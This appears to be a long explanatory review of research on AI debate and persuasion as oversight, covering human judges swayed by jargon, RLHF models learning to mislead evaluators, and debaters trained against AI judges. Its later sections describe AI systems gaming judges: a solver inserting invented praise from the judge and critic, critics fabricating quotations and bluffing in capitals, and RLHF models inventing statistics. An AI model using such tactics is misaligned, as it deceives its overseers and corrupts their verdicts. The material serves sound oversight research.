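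If speaking order does give one side an advantage, developers can deal with that more easily than with jargon, because they control the order. They can alternate it, or have both sides write their openings without seeing each other's, as in the New York protocol. The judge would still have to read one opening before the other.

### How few judges noticed

After giving a verdict, the judges said whether they had noticed biased arguing, which side had done more of it and what kind it was. About 55% of those who read a manipulated debate reported some bias, compared with 49% of those who read a plain one. This suggests that many were guessing or responding to the ordinary partisanship of a debate.

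Only 88 of the 297 judges of manipulated debates (30%) named the side that had used the rhetorical device, and 33 (11%) identified the device. Judges recognised verbosity most often, at 21%, while 6 of 75 judges (8%) recognised jargon.

Judges who correctly identified which side had used the device had chosen that side less often than the other judges had (48% against 63%, p = .014). They may have spotted the device and discounted the argument. But the questions came after the verdict, so some may have rejected a side before deciding it was biased. Either way, these judges were no better at finding the culprit, with 52% answering correctly compared with 51% of the rest. The truthful side used half of the devices, and distrusting a speaker for using jargon gives the wrong answer when that speaker is right.

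Judges who were familiar with the particular kind of bias sided with the debater using it as often as other judges did. Judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy either, and those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. People who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who said they knew them little. That difference was barely significant (p = .048) and was one of many the researchers tested, so it may be due to chance.

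### Judges who relied on physical evidence

Two researchers classified 242 written explanations by the main reason each judge gave. Judges who relied on physical evidence, such as marks or objects, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on anything else, such as a suspect's opportunity or behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges' attention to physical evidence might help, but note that their result doesn't establish this.

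Nearly all of the difference comes from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. The decisive clue was the dents from Fiona's heels, but several of the judges who cited no physical evidence focused on the colonel's large pockets. In the quarterback story, judges who cited physical evidence did worse, with 63% right compared with 76% of the rest. Only three judges cited physical evidence in the other two stories.

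Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from the devices either. In manipulated debates, judges who relied on it chose the side with the device 69% of the time, slightly more than the 62% among all judges who gave an explanation. Debaters can present physical evidence in jargon as easily as anything else.

Judges who pointed to a contradiction did better, and only 2 of the 8 sided with the device. Eight people are too few to support a conclusion, and all eight had read the same story, the one that judges found easiest.

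### What the experiment leaves out

None of the four devices resembles the photograph of the bridge's opening day or the lines about the brass band. The debates were text only, and nobody added a vivid detail unrelated to the crime. The results therefore show that presentation can sway people in a debate, but not whether the truthiness effect also occurs there.

In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues suggest that verdicts can also depend on how confident or emotional a speech is. The detective experiment did not test confidence or emotion, which a debater can change more easily than a picture.

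The study also did not compare debate with consultancy, or with judges who saw no debate. An accuracy of 51% does not mean that debate made these judges worse, since the researchers had picked plausible rivals and kept only debates in which both sides argued well. Unlike the judges in New York, these judges could not ask questions or see quotations that software had verified.

### Why debate can help and still reward presentation

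Other experiments have found that debate improves people's judgments, even on subjects where they already hold strong views. In one, people judged disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change after either hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides or consulting a single adviser. Debate improved accuracy by 4 to 10% compared with consulting a single adviser. It helped people with mainstream beliefs most, improving their accuracy by up to 15.2% on the COVID-19 claims. People with sceptical beliefs, who had often misjudged the claims at first, improved by 4.7%.

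This is consistent with the detective experiment, because the two made different comparisons. One compared how well people judge with and without an opponent present, while the other kept the opponent and compared how well a debater does with and without a rhetorical device. An opponent may expose enough false claims to make judges more accurate overall, while a debater who uses jargon still wins more often than the same debater would in plain language.

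Persuasiveness can help the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) selected and refined arguments for their appeal to a judge. This helped debaters more when they defended the correct answer than when they defended the wrong one, so judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. When consultants became more persuasive, judges became less accurate. The debaters could presumably improve by finding better evidence as well as by sounding better, and the true side usually has more good evidence to find. Liu and colleagues held the evidence nearly constant, so mainly the presentation varied.

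Experiments with weak debaters can miss both the benefits and the risks of debate. When GPT-4 argued in the New York study, judges were right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's poor use of the story. It quoted less than half as densely as the human debaters, and 35% of its quoted material in debates repeated what it had already used. It was also much worse than people at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer. Good results with such a model therefore give limited reassurance about debaters that have learned to win.

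The size of the problem depends on who uses the device and how often. Suppose a judge has a 55% chance of reaching the correct verdict when neither side uses it, and that using it raises a side's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points. The judge would then be right about 64% of the time if only the true side used it, and about 46% of the time, which is worse than chance, if only the false side did.

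If exactly one side uses the device in each debate, and each side does so equally often, the judge's average accuracy stays at 55%. If the false side is the one using it in three out of four debates, the average falls to about 51%, barely better than chance. That might happen if debaters with weak cases have more reason to use it.

A more accurate judge would lose less accuracy. The next table applies the estimated pull of a device, β = 0.366 on the log-odds scale, to judges who start at different levels of accuracy. These starting levels are assumed, except for 84%, which matches the accuracy of the New York judges after debates between people. The pull might also be weaker for judges who have clearer evidence.

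| Correct with no device | Only the true side uses it | Only the false side uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 64% | 46% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% |
| 84% | 88% | 78% |

In the last row, using the device helps either debater win, although the judge is still right far more often than wrong. A debater assigned the wrong answer wins 16% of the time without the device and about 22% with it, and a debater assigned the right answer gains too. Training would therefore push both towards jargon, even while the judge's accuracy made debate look like a success.

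Both sides would probably end up using jargon, a case Liu and colleagues did not test. The two effects might cancel out, or the jargon might make the arguments harder to compare, as irrelevant imagery seemed to do for Smith and Shaffer's students.

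## AI assistants that persuade without an opponent

In the detective experiment, an opponent argued back, though it never addressed the jargon. People who use an AI assistant usually hear no opposing argument. The assistant answers, often with an explanation, and they decide whether to believe it, much as in open consultancy. Researchers can test this simpler setup with far more people than a debate. It also resembles how people rate responses for RLHF, so whatever persuades them here could shape how models write.

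### Longer and surer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the wording of an explanation changes how much people trust the same answer. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or trivia, with a language model's answer to each. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

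In the larger of the two experiments, with 179 people, the researchers kept the answer fixed and varied the explanation's stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and its length. Some explanations were long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some were short (24 to 34 words), and some gave no reasons.

Longer explanations, like most of the photographs, made people more willing to believe an answer but no better at recognising the right ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The figure was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

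The explanations contained reasons, so they were relevant to the answers in a way that the brass band is not relevant to the bridge. An expert might have used the extra text to find a mistake, but these participants mostly could not. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

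Wording that sounded sure also raised confidence strongly. The researchers assigned the wording regardless of how confident the model was, so it gave no information about whether the answer was right. But some of the "not sure" explanations also gave reasons for doubt, so tone may not account for the whole effect.

Expressions of certainty can be useful if they reflect the model's internal confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the two matched, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewarding a system for being believed does little to encourage this match.

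### Learning whom to trust

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learned to discount an unreliable assistant only when they were told the right answers. Participants first answered 30 difficult reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI system for up to five minutes each. For the first four, the system argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how persuasive it was on the fifth.

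With feedback after each conversation, people trusted the helpful system 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong system persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, but the difference was not reliable. A judge overseeing AI on questions nobody can check is in much the same position as the people without feedback.

Conversation was more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. Systems arguing for the truth had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their first answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, though it is not evidence about a physics problem. This was a correlation, and flattery may have been more common in conversations that were already going well. People who enjoy thinking hard resisted persuasion best, which is more encouraging than the conflicting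 results on repetition.

### Facts and style in political persuasion

The largest experiments suggest that AI systems persuade mainly by making many factual claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

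The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to people who had no such conversation. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Recasting the issue in moral terms moved opinion less than the basic instruction did, and so did deep canvassing, a technique that canvassers use in long, sympathetic conversations. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

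Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. This doesn't show that the extra claims caused the difference, because each instruction also changed other things about the conversation. But it is still evidence against the idea that rhetorical technique matters most.

More claims also meant less accuracy. The table shows the share of claims rated accurate for two of the most persuasive models.

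| Model | Told to use facts | Given other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

The errors may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The experiments also cannot show whether people ended up closer to the truth, because there is no set of correct political opinions to compare theirs with.

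Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further. Their replies were also longer, averaging 294 words to the debaters' 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

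The number of claims predicted persuasion better than either the number of words or the number of accurate claims. It explained 89% of the variation between 13 experimental conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These figures are based on averages over whole conditions, so they are little guide to how predictable any one conversation is. Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims they heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

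An assertive tone did not explain the AI's advantage here. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, although it also hedged less. The effect on opinion fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That decline would do little to protect the verdict in a debate, because the judge decides immediately.

*Just the Facts* (2026) separates the effects of length and evidence more directly, in conversations where an AI system argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. Telling the system to be brief roughly halved its output, from 1,226 to 588 words per conversation, with no detectable loss of persuasion. Telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument made it clearly less persuasive.

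This may be consistent with the finding that longer explanations raise confidence, because the short explanations in that experiment had at most a few dozen words, while the brief conversations about conspiracies still averaged almost 18 factual claims. Length may matter most when a shorter text would contain hardly any reasons.

These results suggest that in a debate, a large number of claims is a bigger danger than vivid but irrelevant detail. Some of the claims will be good evidence that a judge should consider. Others will be selective or false, and a judge who cannot check them may give them the same weight. An opponent could challenge only a few of them at a time.

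### Persuading people of something false

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the truth has an advantage when nobody argues the other side. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system then argued for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false.

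In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised people's belief in a theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. People even rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against. The truth did have one advantage in the first experiment, since 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

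A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments changed this. The share of claims in favour of the theories that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. Arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. False evidence therefore seems to have caused much of the original rise in belief, unlike in the political experiments. This is probably because many policies have real facts on both sides, while a false conspiracy theory has few in its favour. The remaining 4.6 points could reflect selective use of true facts, as when the debater for rust quotes one sentence of the engineers' report and leaves out the next.

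Afterwards, an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This rebuttal is the closest these experiments come to adding an opponent, and the result suggests that people can abandon a false belief when someone goes through the evidence. But the experimenters also told participants that the first system had misled them, which is more convincing than an opponent's denial.

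Debate judges always know that both debaters are trying to persuade them, but knowing this may not be enough to make them harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, but *Just the Facts* found no detectable difference when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds.

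### How training on approval can reward persuasion

RLHF could unintentionally train a model to write in the style people prefer. If raters prefer long or assertive answers, the reward model, which learns to predict their preferences, will reward those qualities too. Suppose it gives one point for a correct answer and 0.2 points for each extra paragraph. A model that cannot work out the answer can still earn one point by writing five extra paragraphs.

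There is some evidence that this happens. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on a score learned from Stack Exchange votes produced longer but lower-quality answers. In the 2025 political experiments, researchers deliberately optimized for persuasion. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and added about one factual claim per conversation, but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

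Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They trained small language models on two tasks. One was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. Experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. Computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

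For the reading task, the researchers tried two sources of reward. One imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. The other imitated votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. For programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests, because the students relied on simple tests too.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Mistaken judgments, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
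|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from a change in which problems it failed.

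Most of what the models learned went beyond presentation and involved false evidence or hidden mistakes, which an opponent could in principle expose. The trained reading model invented more believable statistics and quotations, and it stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the evaluators' tests. The study does not show that RLHF teaches models to add irrelevant detail.

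A later attempt to reproduce part of the study casts doubt on whether its training was typical. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code had cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length before the model received them. In roughly 86 to 88% of cases, too little text remained to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the passage text. Neither the model nor the reward models could therefore learn much about which answers were right, but plausible arguments still earned rewards.

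Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with Chatbot Arena rewards, but restored the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup accuracy had stayed around 50%. When they kept the newer model but went back to shortened passages hidden from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

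Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as realistic, since people with little time cannot check a long text either. Their human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these models after training. It is uncertain how often ordinary RLHF produces such models. The failed replication suggests that the risk is greatest when the model cannot find the right answer and whoever rewards it cannot recognise one. Debate judges often cannot recognise the right answer because they cannot see the source text. But the debaters can usually see it, and the judge also has verified quotations and an opponent's objections.

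### Evaluators who know that the system is usually right

Outside experiments, people rarely evaluate a system that is wrong half the time. They often know that it is usually right, which gives them good reason to defer to it. If a system is right 75% of the time, the odds that any one answer is right are 3 to 1 before the evaluator reads the explanation. The evaluator should reject the answer only if the evidence is more than three times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right. For a system that is right 95% of the time, the evidence must be more than 19 times as likely.

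In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with people who knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time." In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. The model's own answer was right for three of the four. Before the conversation, half the participants also read arguments the model had written for both possible answers.

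Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and those who did not were right 69%. In their planned tests, the researchers found no significant benefit from reading both, and accepting the model's answer every time would have given the right answer 75% of the time. On the questions the model got wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be tested in a new study.

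The arguments seem to have made people defer less to the model. Talking to the model multiplied the odds that people gave its answer by about five without the arguments, and by about three with them. The benefit of deferring less is easy to miss in an overall score, because the model's wrong answers, where people need oversight most, made up only a quarter of the total.

The second study gave 106 freelancers more time and resources. Each worked on 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer and then researching it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list made no significant difference. Freelancers who had it got 73% of the questions correct, and those without it got 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

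After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. Someone who finds support for one minor claim in an explanation may come to trust its conclusion too.

The study cannot establish this, because everyone in the two main groups saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research. The wrong answers may also have been to questions where online sources are easy to misread. Ten other people, who researched the questions without any AI help, averaged 73% accuracy. Two of the ten did better than all 106 participants in the main groups, and two did worse than almost all of those participants. A group of ten is too small to show whether seeing the answer first does harm.

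In the conference version of the work, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution that their results apply only to simple methods of oversight. In the first study, neither side responded to the other's argument. A longer debate might help evaluators more by letting the side arguing against the model's answer attack the model's explanation directly.

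## What debaters learn when trained to win over a judge

Liu and colleagues told their models to use jargon and fallacies, but debaters rewarded for winning might learn similar tricks on their own. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Most of the evidence on whether debate encourages or prevents judge hacking comes from experiments with AI judges.

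### Selecting persuasive arguments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. This counts against the simplest fear about rewarding persuasion, which is that debaters get better at arguing convincingly for any answer, true or false, and so make judges less accurate. The researchers made debaters more persuasive by having a model write several versions of each speech and having GPT-4-Turbo pick the one most likely to win over the judge.

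When each speech was chosen from 16 versions, human judges were right after 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. AI judges were right after 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies. The stronger debaters quoted the story more often and more accurately, so selecting speeches to win seems to have produced better evidence.

Presentation still influenced the AI judges. When the researchers asked for speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer ones won more often, so in the main experiments they discarded any speech outside 70 to 150 words. The encouraging result therefore comes from debates in which the researchers had limited the advantage of longer speeches. AI judges were also more accurate when they saw only quotations than when they saw arguments as well, which suggests that the debaters' prose helped the wrong side more than the right one.

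Picking the best of several speeches also exerts much weaker pressure than training, because it can only find what the model already writes. If one speech in 1,000 contains some trick, picking the best of 16 can raise that to at most 16 in 1,000, however well the trick works. Training changes the model itself, so a trick that wins becomes slightly more common, appears more often in the next batch of debates and is rewarded more. Over many updates, a rare trick can become standard. Training can also spread a trick from one question to all the others, whereas selection starts afresh each time.

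Arcadia Alignment, a research group that uses selection as a low-compute substitute for training, lists this last point as a limitation of its experiments, but selection was still enough to produce judge hacking. The group drew 50 solutions to each of its programming problems from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and chose among them by a weaker judge's score. As the group selected more strongly, the chosen solutions became more convincing but were correct less often. This pattern stopped when the judge also read a critique of each solution. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no detectable difference, but the main experiments covered only 28 questions of three kinds and could have missed a small effect.

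### Training debaters on a judge's confidence

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to find that training debaters made a judge more accurate. They used questions about stories that the judge could not read, as in the New York study. The debater was a small open model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had trained on people's verdicts in earlier debates and consultancies. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and the debate continued from both. Training then made the model more likely to write the speech that left the judge more confident in that side.

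The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, winning about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that estimate is very noisy, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated their first. Arnesen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, judge different versions of the debaters and consultants. Debaters' win rates under GPT-4o closely tracked their win rates under the original judge, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to persuade the original judge in particular.

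However, a debater can quote more without presenting more evidence. In one sample debate, a trained debater gets stuck and repeats the same few quoted words dozens of times.

Rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading speeches from two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, so most of the benefit came from having both cases side by side. This is discouraging for efforts to counter irrelevant evidence, because the main defence is an opponent who explains that the evidence proves nothing, and this judge seemed to gain little from such replies, though larger models may write better ones.

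### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a far more capable model, in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers kept the judge frozen, so it could not adapt to anything the trained model learned.

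They compared three formats:

- **A:** A solver writes a solution, and the judge decides whether its final answer is right.
- **AB:** A critic reads the solution and argues against it before the judge decides.
- **ABA:** The solver also replies to the critic.

One model played both solver and critic, with different instructions for each role. It could reason before writing, and neither the judge nor the other side saw that reasoning. The critic did not have to defend a rival answer, unlike the debaters in most of the earlier experiments. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure results, except in a comparison run that rewarded the solver directly for correct answers. That run gives a rough upper limit on what training with a judge could achieve.

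To find out whether training was fooling the judge, they tracked its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN is the number of right answers it rejects, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts have no relation to the truth.

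Suppose a solver gets 75 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 70 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.73. If the solver learns to sound more convincing without getting better at mathematics, the judge might accept 74 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The solver's approval rate rises from 75% to 94%, while the MCC falls to 0.34.

Without a critic in training, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak.

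| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (A) | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (AB) | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. That is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse after peaking. On questions without known answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

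Some of the stability may reflect slower learning. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower when they trained both players, and only half of each batch trained the solver. They also treated several attempts at the same problem as independent in their statistics, which makes the small difference in peak accuracy look more certain than it is.

### Tricks that nobody requested

The solver's instructions were to convince the judge with robust reasoning that was easy to follow. Without a critic, it instead learned to write with unearned authority, rely on shortcuts and sometimes declare the problem itself flawed. It also began to write comments as if it were the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions included such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. For a puzzle about letters in a secretary's in-box, it gave a wrong answer with invented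 remarks from both the judge and the critic, including that the critic "can't find flaws", and the real judge accepted it.

Such remarks are almost entirely nonprobative. Once they appear in nearly every solution, they are about as common in wrong solutions as in right ones, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. But Kenton and colleagues did not test the solver's habits separately, and unjustified steps in the mathematics may have mattered more than the invented praise. The judge also became less thorough during training, and its written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

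Another experiment suggests why training can favour tricks like these. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the solver's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A trick of presentation could then work on every problem, even if the solver learned it from just a few.

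With a critic present, the solver still took shortcuts but did not develop the same hacking habits. The critic, however, learned its own way to hack the judge in early runs without a length limit, where its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. The researchers then penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits stopped the critic from taking over, and training went similarly under each, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players, but they acknowledge that a word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

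Under these limits, the critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped or failed to justify. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, but this rarely won it a majority of votes. In one debate with a 100-word limit, it correctly objected that the solver's minimum could not be reached, and the judge ruled against the solver. In another, it made up an objection to a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected it.

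Telling the critic to be honest did not help for long. Its usual instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and by the end it rarely conceded. The solver also stopped following its instructions when the researchers told it to give convincing wrong answers. It did so at first, then learned to solve the problems correctly because correct solutions won more votes.

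### A judge that cannot solve the problem

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. These tactics easily swayed the judge. The invented quotations are false evidence that a careful judge could have checked against the solution, while the bold type and capitals are only presentation.

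When the solver could reply, it used bold type, capitals and accusations of its own. The judge's verdicts still stayed most reliable in this format, less so with a critic but no reply, and least with the solver alone. With the reply, the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with a critic and the stronger judge. So debate still helped when both sides used emphasis. But the replies also contained arguments, so the experiment cannot show whether the two sides' emphasis cancelled out.

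An extra round of argument may not help every weak judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Irving and Askell suspected a similar threshold for human judges.

### Other remedies and their results

Kenton and colleagues also tried simpler ways to prevent judge hacking. In one, they asked the judge to choose the better of two solutions, on the theory that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to spot. Hacking set in faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions partly for reasons other than correctness. In another, they made the solver write short numbered steps, but its accuracy peaked lower and declined faster.

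Debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, and neither did debates with a critic that never learned. The result for the fixed critic seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that ordinary critiques worked about as well as selected ones. Selection may be too weak for a solver to find answers that get past a fixed critic, while training gives it time to find them. Both findings are preliminary, and the tasks and models differed.

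The researchers also used the known answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether by attacking the solution or defending it. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned more easily to classify solutions as right or wrong when rewarded for that directly. An honest critic may therefore struggle to convince a judge even when it can tell whether a solution is right.

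### Critics that learned to object to everything

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a similar one by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which judge hacking got worse. Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they contained a mistake, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

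The solver improved even though the judge was rejecting so many good solutions, because this kind of training depends on how attempts score relative to each other. If a judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions still score higher on average.

Kenton and colleagues point to differences in the set-up. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the model could already solve most of the problems, and a judge could already assess most of the solutions. They also limited how much the model could reason, whereas Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. When a critic has few real mistakes to find, or can't reason for long enough to find them, learning to sound damning may be its easiest way to win.

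Wells and colleagues instead blame their format, in which the critic always gained from attacking and had the last word. Neither feature can be the whole explanation, because the AB format has both. The 100-word cap on critiques may also have helped by leaving the critic less room for denunciation. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

### Judge hacking without words

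A 2026 experiment with images removes rhetoric. It revisits the 2018 game in which two programs reveal parts of a picture to a weak classifier, and adds consultancy as a comparison. The judge sees only 4 of the picture's 36 squares. The researchers calculated the players' best moves against the judge instead of training the players.

The researchers used quantilizers to control how hard the players optimised. A quantilizer ranks the available options and picks at random from the top fraction, q. When q is 1, it picks at random from all the options, and as q shrinks, it comes closer to always making the best move. Gradually lowering q shows what happens to the judge as the players get stronger.

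The researchers trained the first judge on randomly chosen squares, then froze it. As the consultant optimised harder, the judge named the correct category less often on all six sets of images, and its accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. In debate, accuracy barely changed on most of the sets, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above where it started. Every square the players revealed was genuine, so the consultant fooled the judge only by choosing which squares to show.

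But debate was never more than 2.9 points better than averaging the judge's verdicts over random sets of squares. The opponent seems mainly to have kept the first player from finding rare, misleading combinations of squares, rather than helped the judge reach conclusions it would otherwise have missed.

Next, the researchers trained judges on the games themselves so the judges could learn how players choose evidence. This removed most of debate's advantage. On handwritten digits, when the judge could see which answer the first player was defending, that player named the right digit in about 94% of consultancy games and 93 to 94% of two-turn debates. Longer debates did worse. Much of the benefit of an opponent in this game therefore came from protecting a judge that did not know how players chose their evidence. Training a judge this way requires questions with known answers.

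### How far this applies to people

None of these training experiments used human judges. People share some of the AI judges' weaknesses, such as being more confident in longer explanations, but they would probably notice if a solver wrote the judge's verdict. In the 2024 persuasion study, AI judges were overconfident and human judges of debates were underconfident on the same transcripts.

Unlike a frozen AI judge, a person can change while judging debates. Someone who has read fifty denunciations in capitals might start to discount them, or might tire and check less carefully. People also have weaknesses that a debater trained on an AI judge might never discover, such as believing a claim more readily because it comes with a picture.

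Training takes far more verdicts than people can easily give, so developers would probably train a model to imitate human judges, as Arnesen and colleagues did. Debaters could then learn to exploit that model's mistakes, including some that people would not make. The 0.98 correlation between two AI judges is reassuring about debaters trained to win over an AI judge, but it does not show that their methods would work equally well on people.

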